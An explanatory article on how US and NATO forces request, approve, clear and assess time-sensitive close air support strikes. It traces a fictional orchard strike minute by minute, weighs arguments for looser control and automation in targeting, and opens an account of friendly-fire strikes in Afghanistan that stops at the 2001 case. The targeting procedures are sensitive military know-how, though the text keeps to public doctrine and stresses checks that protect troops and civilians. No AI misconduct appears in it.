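# Time-sensitive close air support: how a strike is requested, approved and assessed, and what automation could change

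## Close air support, time-sensitive targets and the people who approve a strike

Close air support is the use of aircraft against enemy forces so near to friendly troops that air and ground forces must coordinate each attack in detail. Suppose a platoon comes under machine-gun fire from a farmhouse across a field. Two soldiers are already wounded, an armed aircraft is circling overhead, and the platoon leader wants it to attack the farmhouse at once. Before the crew releases a weapon, the soldier who talks to the aircraft has to be sure that the crew is looking at the same farmhouse. Somebody at a headquarters has to check that no artillery is firing through that airspace and that no neighbouring patrol has moved up behind the building. Somebody should ask whether a family lives there, and a commander with the authority to approve the strike has to do so. The gunmen could leave the farmhouse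 while all this is happening.

### Nearness, timing and priority

The US manual *Close Air Support* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2014) defines close air support as a mission against targets close to friendly forces, in which each flight needs detailed integration with those forces' fire and movement. It doesn't specify a distance. The U.S. Air Force's own *Close Air Support* (2020) says closeness depends on the situation and treats the need for detailed integration as the deciding factor. A special-operations team far from any front line can therefore need close air support as much as a battalion at the front.

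Air staffs plan most attacks in advance and publish them in an air tasking order, which tells each unit what to fly and when. Deliberate targeting covers targets known early enough to include in the order. Dynamic targeting covers targets that are found too late or whose status changes after the order is published. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* warns against taking deliberate to mean fixed and dynamic to mean mobile. Planners can schedule attacks on most mobile targets, and a fixed target such as a building can come up too late to schedule.

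*Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's general manual on targeting, defines a time-sensitive target as one that the joint force commander has validated as needing an immediate response, either because it endangers friendly forces or civilians, or soon will, or because it is valuable and fleeting. The joint force commander is the officer in charge of all the services' forces in an operation. The manual's examples are a ship carrying weapons of mass destruction towards the force and a hunted enemy leader who has just been located. Only the joint force commander may give a target this status, and in doing so he accepts a higher risk and may divert aircraft and sensors from other work. Subordinate commanders can nominate targets, and those he turns down may still be handled quickly as "component-critical" targets.

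An attack on the farmhouse would be close air support because the platoon is close to it, and dynamic targeting because nobody planned the attack in advance. The farmhouse is urgent to the platoon, but it is almost certainly not a time-sensitive target in the formal sense. A missile launcher 200 kilometres from the nearest friendly soldier may well be one, but attacking it would not be close air support. An air attack that planners scheduled the day before to support a dawn assault is close air support but not dynamic targeting.

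Practitioners use the terms more loosely than this. Pratzner, a former commander of the US Air Force's targeting centre, observes in *The Current Targeting Process* (2016) that American and NATO professionals often use "time-sensitive targeting" and "dynamic targeting" interchangeably. The U.S. Air Force's *Introduction to Targeting* (2019) gives an example of how the meanings overlap. Ground troops want a bridge destroyed at a set hour to trap an enemy column, so the attack is both planned and time-sensitive. The column then arrives early, and an aircraft has to divert from another mission to hit the bridge. Some airmen wanted to reserve "time-critical" for the second situation, but the U.S. Air Force later dismissed the distinction as making no difference. The loose usage creates one real problem, because the formal label means that a very senior officer has weighed the target and accepted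 extra risk for it, which has not happened when a platoon's emergency is called time-sensitive over the radio. In "time-sensitive close air support", the word has its everyday meaning, and the phrase refers to support for troops against a target that was not planned for and may soon be gone.

### What each person knows and can stop

Within his area, all other forces support the ground commander. He sets the priority of targets, the effect he wants and the timing. He knows where his soldiers are and where they are about to go, which cannot be seen reliably from the air. He can also withdraw the request.

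The terminal attack controller is the qualified person who directs the attacking aircraft and decides whether to clear them to release weapons. The attack does not go ahead without that clearance. US forces call a controller on the ground a joint terminal attack controller (JTAC), and a specially qualified pilot can do the same job from the air. The controller knows what the ground commander intends and what the crew has so far understood of it. A joint fires observer, a soldier with less extensive qualifications, may pass target data to the controller but has no authority to clear a release. The Joint Chiefs of Staff let either of them call an abort at any time.

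The aircrew know what their sensors show and the condition of their aircraft. They choose their tactics within the limits the controller sets. Every attack also requires the controller to confirm that the crew, or a third party helping them, has the correct target, a step the manual calls correlation. A crew that cannot match the description to anything below can halt the attack by saying so.

Fire-support staff at the headquarters, many of them artillery soldiers, know where friendly guns are firing and where the boundaries between units lie. They carry out clearance of fires, the check that an attack will not hit friendly troops, aircraft in flight or protected places, and they can hold back the aircraft or the guns. The Joint Chiefs of Staff consider coordinating the timing of aircraft and artillery to be among these staff's hardest jobs, because the aim is to keep both in action. Air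 operations staff know which aircraft are available and which mission would lose one if it were diverted. They handle requests that came too late for the schedule, and they can leave a request unfilled or keep an aircraft out of a block of airspace. In a US Army division, both groups work in the joint air-ground integration center, a cell that coordinates fires and airspace.

The intelligence analyst may have watched the place for hours or days, or may have reports from someone who has. He advises but cannot approve or veto a strike. He can report that the evidence does not support the identification, or that the building is on the no-strike list, which records places such as hospitals and schools that nobody may attack without special authority. The legal adviser is a military lawyer who knows the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the commander's orders on when his forces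 may use force. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe his job as advising the commander, who makes the decision. For an attack the size of the one on the farmhouse, there may be neither an analyst nor a lawyer on the line.

A named commander above these people holds engagement authority, the power to decide that a given target may be attacked, and may delegate it to someone lower down. The Air Land Sea Space Application Center's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for the Theater Air-Ground System* (2024), a handbook on how the services' air-control organisations fit together, lists rules of engagement and targeting priorities among the things the joint force commander provides to everyone below him. Engagement authority is easily confused with clearance to release, because the same person may convey both over the radio. Even if an attack on the farmhouse has been approved, the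 aircraft still needs clearance to release its weapons on a given pass, which depends on where the platoon is at that moment.

### Find, fix, track, target, engage, assess

US and NATO forces divide dynamic targeting into the same six steps. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe them as follows.

1. **Find.** Sensors or people detect something that might be a target, and staff decide whether to pursue it now, leave it to a later plan, keep looking, or drop it.
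2. **Fix.** Staff turn more sensors on it to establish where it is, how long the chance to attack will last, and what it is, up to positive identification: reasonable certainty, under the rules of engagement, that it is a lawful target.
3. **Track.** Somebody keeps it under observation, and if they lose it the work goes back to fix and possibly to find.
4. **Target.** Staff check it against the commander's guidance, the law and the no-strike list, forecast the harm to civilians, clear the area and choose a means of attack, and the commander approves or refuses.
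5. **Engage.** The order goes to the crew, who must receive and understand it, and everyone involved goes on checking the identification in case something changes.
6. **Assess.** Observers make a first estimate of what the weapon hit and with what effect, which begins the battle damage assessment.

The steps overlap in practice, and staff often start the checks for the target step while the fix step is still under way. Finding, fixing, tracking and assessing take up sensor time, while targeting and engaging take up people's time and require decisions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that the target step can take a long time because it has so many requirements, and that one aircraft with both sensors and weapons may be able to carry out the whole sequence itself, with much shorter coordination and approval. This is the fastest arrangement, but it also has the fewest people looking at the target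 independently.

These descriptions come from public copies of the manuals, which lag behind the ones in use. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy* chart (March 2025) lists current joint manuals as open only to holders of a military access card. A 2019 edition has replaced the 2014 manual on close air support. The services also restrict distribution of their detailed handbook, the Air Land Sea Space Application Center's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022). Still, the outline of the process seems not to have changed. The Joint Targeting School still teaches the same six steps for both dynamic and time-sensitive targets, according to its *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026).

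### Software that carries, recommends or acts

Software can enter at any of the six steps. What matters for the chain of approval is how much it settles without a person.

Some software only transmits information. A controller enters the location of the farmhouse on a tablet and it appears on a display in the cockpit, so the crew doesn't have to copy it down from the radio. People still make the same judgements. The crew makes fewer copying errors, but a wrong location on the tablet reaches the cockpit as quickly as a correct one.

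Decision-support software detects, ranks or recommends, and leaves the formal decision to a person. It may mark a shape in drone video as a truck, rank ten possible targets, or propose a course of action, such as a particular combination of aircraft, weapon, route and time. It is harder to judge how much of the decision the person actually makes, because that depends on whether they have the time and independent information to disagree, and on how prone they are to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

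Software acts when it causes something that no person decided on in that instance. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, a report on the US military's use of artificial intelligence in its 2026 campaign against Iran, retired general Ross Coffman gives the example of a weapon that fires when its sensor detects movement. He attributes such designs to America's adversaries, but the article includes no evidence for this. Dean Korsak, a retired Air Force officer, cites the landmine as a much older example. Software also acts when it closes a block of airspace without a person's approval, though the stakes are lower. The same product may carry information at one step, recommend at the next and act at a third.

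A practical way to tell whether software is recommending an attack or acting is to ask what happens if the person responsible does nothing. The software is only recommending if the proposal stays on the screen, but it is acting if the attack goes ahead unless somebody objects, even if an officer is watching.

David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, draws a simpler distinction in the same Task & Purpose report, between AI that supports the "kill chain" (the process of identifying and striking targets) and AI that controls it. This separates out AI control, the case that most worries the public, but it groups a text message with a ranked list of targets, and the two affect an approving officer quite differently. There is a good argument for the ranked list. Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose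 that he had too few analysts to process all the information his forces collected, so much of it went unused. A recommendation drawn from that unused material could give a commander information he would otherwise never have had, including a reason not to strike. It could also give him more possible targets than he has time to consider, because finding targets faster does not by itself speed up the decisions in the target step.

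### Why speed matters, and why each approval exists

Delay keeps the platoon under fire for longer and may mean more wounded. The target may also leave and reappear somewhere worse. A less obvious problem is that the information behind the strike goes out of date. In the ten minutes after an identification at a farmhouse, the gunmen may have left, a second squad may have moved round to the back wall, or a family may have come up from the cellar. A slow approval can therefore produce a strike that is both late and less safe than a quick one would have been.

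Each approval guards against a particular mistake, usually with information that nobody else has. The controller guards against an attack on the wrong building or on his own side. Clearance of fires keeps the aircraft out of the path of shells and the bomb off the neighbouring patrol. The commander uses the collateral damage estimate, a forecast of harm to civilians, to weigh that harm against the military gain, as the law of war requires. The estimate also determines how senior the approving commander must be. The Joint Chiefs of Staff add that avoiding civilian deaths is in the military's own interest, because such deaths can lead to restrictions on later operations. An approver who has nothing to add to what the others already know can fairly be called a source of delay, but the two minutes he takes may be the most useful in the sequence if he has the only map that shows the other patrol.

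Some officers think close air support is controlled too tightly. Brady (2020), then a major, argues that people confuse its mission, which is to affect the enemy on behalf of troops, with its procedures, which exist to reduce the risk of killing those troops. He thinks only some missions need the level of control that forces habitually apply, and that this habit would do serious harm in a war against an equal opponent. The manual already allows some flexibility. Under two of its three "types of control" the controller keeps control of each attack separately, while under the third he may allow several attacks within one engagement. Brady's argument is strongest where friendly troops are well clear of the target and everybody knows it. It is weaker in the farmhouse example, where the platoon is a field away and its exact position is in doubt. It also doesn't address the checks that protect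 civilians, who may be in the building however far away the soldiers are.

Pratzner describes the pressures to speed up and slow down targeting as equal, and recalls that he and his colleagues wanted more time in every planning effort of his 17 years in the field. He was talking mostly about deliberate plans, where more time is at least conceivable. For dynamic targeting, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general standard of care in the intelligence, but accept that staff may know the target in less detail when they attack it. They count a target as ready once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements. Somebody with a few minutes to decide has to judge what is enough, for example when a farmhouse has a machine gun in one window and there is no information on who else is inside.

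## One strike followed from the request to the damage assessment

A patrol is walking beside a dry canal when three mortar shells land in the next field. The patrol leader sees smoke rising from a walled orchard on the edge of a village, about 1,500 metres away, and reports a mortar team there. The example is fictional, and the times below are guesses for a fairly good day, when the radios work and some aircraft are already in the air.

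The procedure is real, and most of it follows the newest editions in ordinary public circulation, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Close Air Support* (25 November 2014) and *Joint Publication 3-60* (28 September 2018). *Less Is More* (Brady, 2021) quotes enough of the 2019 close air support manual to show some of what has changed since the 2014 edition. Brady, the A-10 pilot who complained of overly tight control in 2020, commanded a fighter squadron by 2021.

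Real strikes vary too much for any one timeline to be typical. Air & Space Forces Magazine once relayed an airman's report that soldiers usually got close air support within 10 minutes, but the item includes no data and doesn't specify when the 10 minutes begin. In the invented case, the aircraft arrive after 9 minutes and begin their first attack run after 17.

### The request and the headquarters that stay silent

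The patrol leader has a joint fires observer with him who can see the orchard and passes its location to the terminal attack controller. The controller, not the patrol leader, talks to the aircraft, and he is the only man here qualified to clear it to attack. He is with the company commander on a low hill three kilometres back and can't see into the orchard, so he relies on what the observer sees. NATO's training standard for controllers, *ATP-3.3.2.2* (2022), separates the observer's and controller's jobs in the same way. The US Air Force's *Joint Terminal Attack Controller (JTAC) Training Program* (2023) sets minimum standards for training and certifying controllers.

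The company commander has to decide whether to request aircraft. His own mortars could fire sooner, but there are houses beside the orchard, and he would like an aircrew to look at the orchard before anyone shoots. Targeting staff call the enemy mortar team an unanticipated target because nobody knew about it. An unscheduled target is one they knew about but had not chosen to attack in the current cycle. It may already have a file, with photographs and perhaps a finished estimate of the harm to civilians. The mortar team has no file, so the staff have to put one together while the shells are landing.

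At minute 2 the controller sends an immediate request, meaning one made too late for the air tasking order. Over the radio, he follows the headings of the standard request form: who is asking, what the target is and where, what effect the commander wants, and when. The request goes directly to the air support operations center, the Air Force element that handles close air support for a division. In this case the center is inside the joint air-ground integration center.

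Battalion and brigade headquarters lie between the company and the division, but neither has to pass the request on. Their air liaison teams listen on the same radio network, and under American procedure for immediate requests, silence from an intermediate headquarters counts as consent. A headquarters might object because it can deal with the target using its own artillery, or because it knows something about the orchard that the company doesn't. The arrangement relies on a liaison structure that the Army and Air Force formalised in 1973 and that was still in effect in 2023, according to NDU Press (2025). Under an agreement between the two services' chiefs of staff, each service supplies trained liaison staff at set levels of command.

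Without the rule, each headquarters would have to receive the request, consider it and send it on. The company would wait through two more conversations, and each relay would be another chance to copy a number wrongly. The rule's weakness is that silence can mean either that an officer has no objection or that he never heard the request. In the invented case, the battalion's liaison officer heard the request, checked his map and had no objection, while the brigade's liaison officer had left the radio to take another call. Nobody on the network could tell these two silences apart, and a later investigator would struggle to as well. A one-word acknowledgement would at least show that somebody was listening, though not that he had thought about the request.

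Silence on the radio counts as consent only to the request for aircraft. A person must explicitly confirm that the people in the orchard are a lawful target, that the commander has approved an attack on them, and that the crew may release a weapon.

At minute 4 the air operations staff assign two jets that were circling over another company, ten minutes' drive to the north. That company now has no aircraft overhead. The staff could instead have launched aircraft waiting on the ground, which would have taken longer, or pulled a pair off a planned mission. They can look up which aircraft are nearest and how much fuel they have, but they must judge which company can better do without the jets, and they have seen neither place.

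How fast they can do this depends partly on work done the day before. Rodriguez (2024), in *Maintaining the Purpose of Targeting Products for Effective Execution in the JAGIC*, argues that Army leaders sometimes treat all targeting as dynamic and let their planning documents lose their purpose. Coordination in the integration center then takes longer, he says, and valuable targets move or disperse before anyone can attack them. Rodriguez wrote this as a warrant officer on an Army course, and it is a practitioner's argument more than a measurement. It is still plausible, because a staff that has already settled which targets matter most and who may approve what has less to decide at minute 4.

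### Identification, protected places and other people's shells

During the five minutes the jets need to arrive, the staff check the no-strike list, begin the collateral damage estimate and start clearance of fires, using the observer's location for the orchard. If they waited for the crew to identify the target and then did these jobs one after another, the first attack run in this example would begin at minute 28 instead of minute 17.

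For the no-strike check, an analyst compares the location with the no-strike list and finds a school 240 metres away, far enough not to rule out an attack but near enough to affect the estimate. Some of the analyst's information comes from the civil-military operations staff, who advise a joint headquarters on protecting civilians and protected sites. The list can be out of date. If a doctor opened a clinic last month in the house nearest the orchard and nobody reported it, the analyst will find no entry, just as if the house were not a protected site.

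The collateral damage estimate is a calculation, but people choose what goes into it. The staff need the location, the kind of weapon, the type of building nearby and the number of people likely to be inside at this hour. Photographs give them a decent idea of the buildings, but nobody has counted the people. The method also assumes that the weapon works as designed, and it can't allow for a person who walks into the orchard after the staff have finished. Under the invented rules for this operation, the result leaves the decision with the battalion commander. If the mortar had been in the middle of the village, the decision would have gone up to brigade or division.

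The jets check in at minute 9. The controller tells the crews what has happened, where the patrol is and where the observer thinks the mortar is. The crews point their sensors at the orchard and see three people close together under the trees, with a long object on the ground between them. A fourth person is walking away towards the houses. The observer sees another puff of smoke, and a moment later a shell lands near the canal.

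Together, the smoke, the shell and the group around the object are enough for a positive identification of the three people under the trees. They are much weaker evidence against the fourth person, who may have carried ammunition or may be the farmer who owns the orchard. Correlation does not resolve this, because it can confirm that the crew is looking at the right orchard but not who is in it.

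The crew's sensor also puts the group about 70 metres nearer to the houses than the observer did. The staff take a minute to rerun the estimate, and they check the distance to the school. Working in parallel meant that the early checks used a provisional location, and somebody has to remember that. If the crew don't pass on the new location and the commander gets the old estimate, he will approve an attack on the wrong place.

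Meanwhile, the staff handling clearance of fires have found two problems. An artillery battery is firing across the valley, and a helicopter is on its way to collect a casualty from another unit. Staff can keep aircraft and shells apart by distance, height, time or some combination, and the manual has a diagram for each. Here they use height to separate aircraft from the artillery fire, and ask the helicopter to hold to the south for a few minutes. Much of this is lookup and arithmetic, which staff increasingly do on shared digital displays, but they have to use judgement when the record may be out of date. The display shows a reconnaissance section 900 metres from the orchard, but that position is 35 minutes old, so the fire-support officer radios the section to check. The soldiers have not moved, and he reports the area clear at minute 12.

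### What the ground commander approves

The battalion commander approves the strike at minute 13. He knows the patrol's position, the identification, the revised estimate and the result of the clearance check. He also knows that his soldiers are due to meet the village elders in two days, which none of the specialists has been considering.

In his 2020 article, Brady describes the land commander as in a sense "buying" the effects of an air attack in his area, since he has to live with a blocked road, a ruined wall or an angry village after the aircraft leave. Brady gives this as one reason why the land commander approves both the target and the release of weapons. Another is to prevent an attack on friendly troops. Here the battalion commander could reasonably refuse even though the attack is lawful and the estimate is low, for example because the patrol can move behind the canal bank. If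 he thought the patrol could not escape, he might instead invoke self-defence, a separate ground for attack with a shorter route to approval.

He should spell out that the approval covers only the people around the mortar in the orchard now, not whoever walked towards the houses.

### The brief, the readback and the three types of control

Before giving details, the controller outlines the attack in a sentence that practitioners call the game plan, which states at least the type of control and the method of attack. The method determines how the crew will find the target. In a "bomb on target" attack they must find it themselves, by eye or with a sensor, while in a "bomb on coordinate" attack they may rely on a location that the controller supplies. A crew working only from coordinates may have no view of the place to check them against, so fewer people may notice a mistake.

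The type of control settles what the controller must see and how many attacks he clears at once.

Under Type 1, the controller must see both the attacking aircraft and the target, and he clears each attack separately. This gives him the most direct check, because he can see whether the aircraft is pointing where he wants it to go.

Under Type 2 he still clears each attack separately, but he doesn't have to see the aircraft and the target for himself. He may be behind a hill, or the aircraft may be too high to spot, so he relies on an observer, video from the aircraft or some other source. Whether this is less safe than Type 1 depends mostly on the quality of that source. A controller with a good observer and live video may know more about an orchard than one who has only a poor view of it from the ground.

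Under Type 3, one clearance covers several attacks within a single engagement, subject to restrictions the controller sets, such as an area, a kind of target or a time limit. The controller doesn't have to see the aircraft or the target. The crew choose when to attack within those restrictions and report when they start and finish. The controller keeps listening and can stop them.

The controller on the hill chooses Type 2. He can't see the orchard, which rules out Type 1, and with houses so near he wants to decide on every attack, which rules out Type 3.

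Brady traces how the choice widened through successive editions of the manual. In 2003 Type 1 was the default, and controllers had to announce the type when aircraft checked in. The 2009 edition dropped the announcement, and the 2014 edition added the two methods of attack and the game plan itself, so a controller now has six combinations for any target. Brady attributes the changes to satellite-guided weapons and to experience in Iraq and Afghanistan, where crews and controllers planned less together beforehand while rules of engagement demanded closer control to limit harm to civilians.

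The controller then gives the crew the brief, a fixed sequence of nine items usually called the 9-line. It includes the target's description and location and the position of the nearest friendly troops, and the controller adds restrictions at the end. Its purpose is to help the crew work out whether they have the information to do the job, and Brady found the wording of that purpose unchanged from the 1995 edition to the 2019 one. The brief is not supposed to dictate the crew's tactics, which he thinks many controllers forget. He once received a game plan that specified which aircraft would attack which of two targets, with what weapons, from where and how far apart in time. His own version of the plan gave only the type of control, the method of attack and that there were two target locations, and left the rest to the flight leader.

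His complaint is partly about speed, because a crew that receives an unworkable plan has to spend time arguing about it. The controller knows which restrictions protect the troops and the houses, and the crew know what their aircraft can do, so a brief with too many tactical instructions takes decisions away from the people with the better information. It can also obscure the one restriction that matters, which the crew still need to be told. In the orchard attack, the controller forbids any attack on people who have reached the houses, a limit set by the battalion commander that the crew could not work out for themselves.

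The crew read back the location, the elevation and the restrictions. The controller should hear if they have swapped two digits, but the readback won't reveal a mistake that was already in his own notes. To catch that, the procedure relies on correlation. The observer describes a square orchard with a broken gate on the canal side, the crew describe what they see, they agree, and by minute 16 everyone is satisfied. The crew and the observer had started comparing descriptions before the brief, a sequence common enough that the 2014 edition added advice on how to handle it.

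### An aborted run and a low pass

The lead aircraft begins its run at minute 17 and reports that it is inbound. The controller must now clear it or abort it.

The controller is about to clear the attack when the observer sees two people pushing a handcart along the lane beside the orchard wall. The observer calls an abort and the aircraft flies on. The observer had no authority to clear the attack, but nobody asks him to prove that the people are civilians before obeying his abort. Stopping an attack is deliberately easier than clearing one, because an unnecessary abort usually delays the attack by only a few minutes, although that delay may be dangerous for a patrol under fire.

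The battalion commander asks for a low pass, which the manual classes as a "show of force". The pass may give the crew another look, from a different angle and below some of the haze or foliage. The noise and sight of the aircraft may also warn people without anyone firing. Civilians may leave, and fighters may decide to stop. If the ground commander only needed the mortar to stop firing while his patrol got away, a low pass can solve his problem completely.

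A low pass brings the aircraft within range of ground weapons that could not have reached it higher up. It also takes the aircraft through airspace where the staff may have routed shellfire, so they must clear the pass as they would an attack. The pass will alert the mortar team if it had not already noticed the jets. It often gives the crew a worse view than they already have, because a sensor that can watch one spot from a distance may show more than a pilot can take in while flying past at speed. People on the ground may also not understand that the pass is a warning. A family that hears a jet overhead may run indoors, into the house that the estimate treated as the danger.

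At minute 19 the aircraft passes low over the village. The people with the cart drop it and run back up the lane. The three in the orchard crouch by the wall, then return to the mortar, and the observer sees them fire again. This strengthens the identification, but the pass has also set people in the village moving, so the crew and observer search the lane once more. The fire-support officer confirms that the helicopter is still holding to the south. The battalion commander repeats his approval. At minute 22 the second run begins, the controller clears it, and the crew release one weapon.

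### What anyone can tell from the smoke

The first damage assessment comes at minute 24. When the dust over the orchard thins, the crew see the mortar tube on its side and two people lying still. They can't find the third. The observer sees that part of the orchard wall is gone and the nearest house is standing. The controller records the time, location and result, and the crew send a report to the air operations staff.

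Targeting staff normally assess physical damage and functional damage separately, then the effect on the larger enemy force. The crew can judge the physical damage to the mortar tube fairly well. The functional assessment is whether the team can still fire, which depends on whether there is a second tube. The effect on the enemy in the district may take weeks to work out. Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine treats combat assessment as a continuous process and allows analysts outside the theatre to help, so people who did not carry out the attack can also examine the evidence.

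Civilian harm is the hardest part of the damage to see from the air. The crew accurately report that they saw none, but they could not see behind the wall or inside the house. If a clerk typing the daily summary shortens "no civilian casualties observed" to "no civilian casualties", the summary makes a claim about the whole village based only on what a camera showed. Someone has to go there and ask to find out whether civilians were harmed, and after an air attack the troops may have no plan to go.

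At minute 26 the observer sees two people run from the orchard into the house, one of them carrying something. The controller has to consider a re-attack, which under Type 2 he must clear separately. He would also need a new identification, a new estimate and a new decision from the battalion commander, because the first identification was of people around a mortar, the estimate was for a weapon landing in an orchard, and the commander had ruled out the houses. If the people had stayed with the mortar, most of the earlier work would still apply, and the controller could have shortened the brief.

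Type 3 control would not have changed the answer. The crew could have attacked the mortar again without asking, but their clearance would have covered only the area up to the orchard wall. NATO's training rules treat a re-attack as a separate act of control. *ATP-3.3.2.2* allows a controller to count one immediate re-attack, but no more, after an unsuccessful first attempt towards the number of attacks he must control to stay current.

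The company commander doesn't ask for another attack. The mortar is out of action and the patrol has reached the canal bank.

### The other chain of approval

Every step so far has gone through the ground commander. He asked for the aircraft and set the restrictions, and the controller who gave the final clearance was acting for him. The joint force commander never heard about the orchard and did not need to, because he had already shaped the attack through the rules of engagement and his priorities.

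Suppose that on the same afternoon an intelligence cell finds a ballistic missile launcher 90 kilometres behind the enemy's front line. This time the chain starts with the joint force commander. Before the operation, he issued guidance that set the criteria for a time-sensitive target, the standard for identifying one, what his forces may do about it, and who may validate targets on his behalf. The air, land and maritime components prepared procedures for such targets. Once the launcher is found, staff check it against the guidance, a legal adviser comments, and the component with the best means of reaching it attacks. The strike doesn't need a terminal attack controller because no friendly troops are close to the target.

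The commanders in the two chains know different things, so each would be badly placed to make the other's decision. A battalion commander knows where his patrol is and what the village means to him, while the joint force commander knows why one launcher is worth diverting aircraft from six other missions and what his government would think of a strike near a border.

Trouble is most likely where the chains meet. If the launcher drives into the land commander's area, the air component can't simply attack it, because the land commander may have a patrol there that nobody in the air headquarters knows about. The 2018 targeting manual added a discussion of how one component attacks a time-sensitive target in another's area. If the launcher parks in the orchard, in front of the patrol, the attack needs the controller's clearance as well as the joint force commander's priority, because the target's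 importance doesn't make the strike safer for the soldiers by the canal.

### Brady's convoy

Brady's 2020 article starts with a strike that falls between these chains. A crew has found an enemy convoy 40 kilometres from the nearest friendly troops. A controller hundreds of kilometres away tells the crew by satellite radio that they have approval, then gives them a full close air support brief, including the type of control, the weapon, the interval between weapons and the direction of attack. Brady based the example on a real event in Operation Inherent Resolve, the American-led campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria.

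Brady argues that the procedure served no purpose because there was no danger of hitting friendly troops. He blames a habit of classing every attack on land forces as either close air support or air interdiction, which means attacks far enough from friendly troops that they need little detailed coordination. The US Air Force's *Counterland Operations* (2020) uses the same two categories. On the map, the border between them tends to be the fire support coordination line. Doctrine writers insist that this line only marks where coordination requirements change, but in Brady's experience people treat every attack on the near side of it as close air support. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Army often drew the line more than 100 kilometres ahead of its troops, and in more recent exercises it was 30 to 40 kilometres ahead. Across that wide area, crews wait for a controller to assign them a target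 when they could find and attack targets on their own initiative.

Brady thinks the waiting comes from treating aircraft like artillery. A gun crew usually fires at a location that somebody else has found, but aircrew can generally see what they are attacking and can find targets themselves. He also reports that in ten years of practising close air support he saw few missions planned in advance, and that when a plan existed, controllers and crews still read the whole brief over the radio although nothing had changed.

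Most of his remedies already exist. A land commander could draw a second line closer to his troops, as the Marine Corps does, and let aircraft beyond it work under interdiction rules. He could also issue briefs in advance under Type 3 control, or mark out areas where crews may attack within stated restrictions. If a target appeared elsewhere, or the troops moved, the controller would go back to clearing attacks one at a time. In support, Brady cites the preference in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Fire Support* (2019) for "decentralized execution based on mission-type orders", which state the aim and leave the method to subordinates.

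American forces have worked like this on a large scale. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Armed Overwatch* reports that in the month of major combat in Iraq in 2003, 15,592 aim points, or 79 per cent of the air attack effort, came under close air support or "kill box" interdiction, in which aircraft hunt within a marked block of ground. Much of this was Type 3, in which controllers clear aircraft to attack in a certain area for a certain time, and the Army's senior ground commander was pleased with it. The case supports Brady's claim that looser control is workable. But the enemy was a uniformed army with tanks, often in open country, and a crew could identify a tank column more easily than a few men and a pickup truck in a Syrian town.

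Brady's convoy example also contains two delays, the approval and the brief, but he argues only about the brief. The controller begins by saying that approval has come through, so somebody had already considered whether the convoy was a lawful target and whether to attack it. That may have taken far longer than the brief, but Brady gives no times for either. If the approval took half an hour and the brief took three minutes, dropping the brief would have made little difference to the convoy's chances of escape. To save the half hour, a commander would have to let the crew decide that the vehicles were hostile, which is a much larger change than leaving out a procedure designed to protect troops who were 40 kilometres away.

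He is right on the narrower point that a controller who can't see the target and has no troops to protect adds little by dictating the direction of attack. If the controller has a restriction that protects civilians, he can pass it on without the rest of the brief.

### The steps sorted by the kind of work

The table classifies each step of the orchard strike by the main kind of work it involves. Transmission moves information from one person to another and succeeds if the information arrives unchanged. A lookup compares something with a record. A calculation turns inputs into a figure. A step is a judgement if two competent people with the same information could reasonably disagree about the answer. This classification is not part of doctrine, and several steps involve more than one kind of work.

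| Step | Invented minute | Kind of work | Who can halt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding to ask for aircraft | 0–2 | Judgement | Company commander |
| Sending the request | 2 | Transmission | Company commander, by withdrawing it |
| Review by battalion and brigade | 2–4 | Judgement, with silence counting as consent | Either headquarters, by objecting |
| Assigning aircraft | 4 | Lookup of what is available, then judgement about who loses it | Air operations staff |
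| No-strike check | 5–12 | Lookup | Analyst can report a protected place; commander then halts |
| Collateral damage estimate | 5–12 | Calculation from partly judged inputs | Commander, or a more senior one if the result requires it |
| Clearance of fires | 5–12 | Lookup and calculation; judgement where positions are old | Fire-support and air operations staff |
| Positive identification | 9–12 | Judgement | Crew, observer or controller, by reporting doubt; commander |
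| Ground commander's approval | 13 | Judgement | Battalion commander |
| Brief and readback | 13–16 | Transmission | Controller or crew |
| Correlation | 10–16 | Judgement | Crew, observer or controller |
| Final clearance, first run | 17 | Judgement | Controller, observer or crew; here the observer did |
| Low pass | 19 | Judgement about what people do in response | Battalion commander, controller, crew or airspace staff |
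| Final clearance, second run | 22 | Judgement | Controller, observer or crew |
| First damage assessment | 24 | Judgement from partial observation, then transmission | Nothing to halt; any observer can dispute it |
| Re-attack | 26 | Judgement, with earlier lookups and calculations repeated if the target has changed | Ground commander, controller, observer or crew |

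## Friendly-fire strikes in Afghanistan, 2001 and 2014

In the orchard example, the fire-support officer distrusted a position that was 35 minutes old and radioed the soldiers to ask whether they had moved. In December 2001 and June 2014, American bombers killed American and Afghan soldiers in Afghanistan because nobody made a similar check in time. In the first strike, a controller sent a bomber his own location as the target. In the second, a controller and a bomber crew mistook six soldiers on their own side for the enemy, partly because they all believed the aircraft could detect the soldiers' marker lights.

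The evidence for the two strikes is uneven. Military investigators wrote a long report on the 2014 strike and released it with most names and all recommendations blacked out. The detailed account of the 2001 strike comes from defence officials who spoke to reporters anonymously while the military was still studying what had happened.

### North of Kandahar, 5 December 2001

A team of Green Berets, the US Army's special forces, was escorting the Afghan leader Hamid Karzai and his fighters towards Kandahar, the Taliban's last stronghold. After two days of fighting they held the village of Showali Kowt, ten miles from the city, and a second team had joined them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai*, a commander in the second team wanted aircraft to attack the Taliban still on the ridges across the river. An Air Force controller worked out the distance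 to them and radioed coordinates to a B-52. At about 9.30 in the morning a 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb landed among the Afghan fighters and Green Berets, about 30 metres from the clinic the Americans were using as a headquarters. Flying glass cut Karzai, who was meeting advisers next door.

The controller was using a hand-held satellite positioning receiver to calculate the Taliban's coordinates, and he changed its battery before sending them. When the receiver came back on, it displayed its own location. He needed to enter the target again, but he read out the coordinates on the screen instead. According to *Friendly fire deaths traced to dead battery* (2002), he did not know that the receiver would display its own location after a battery change.

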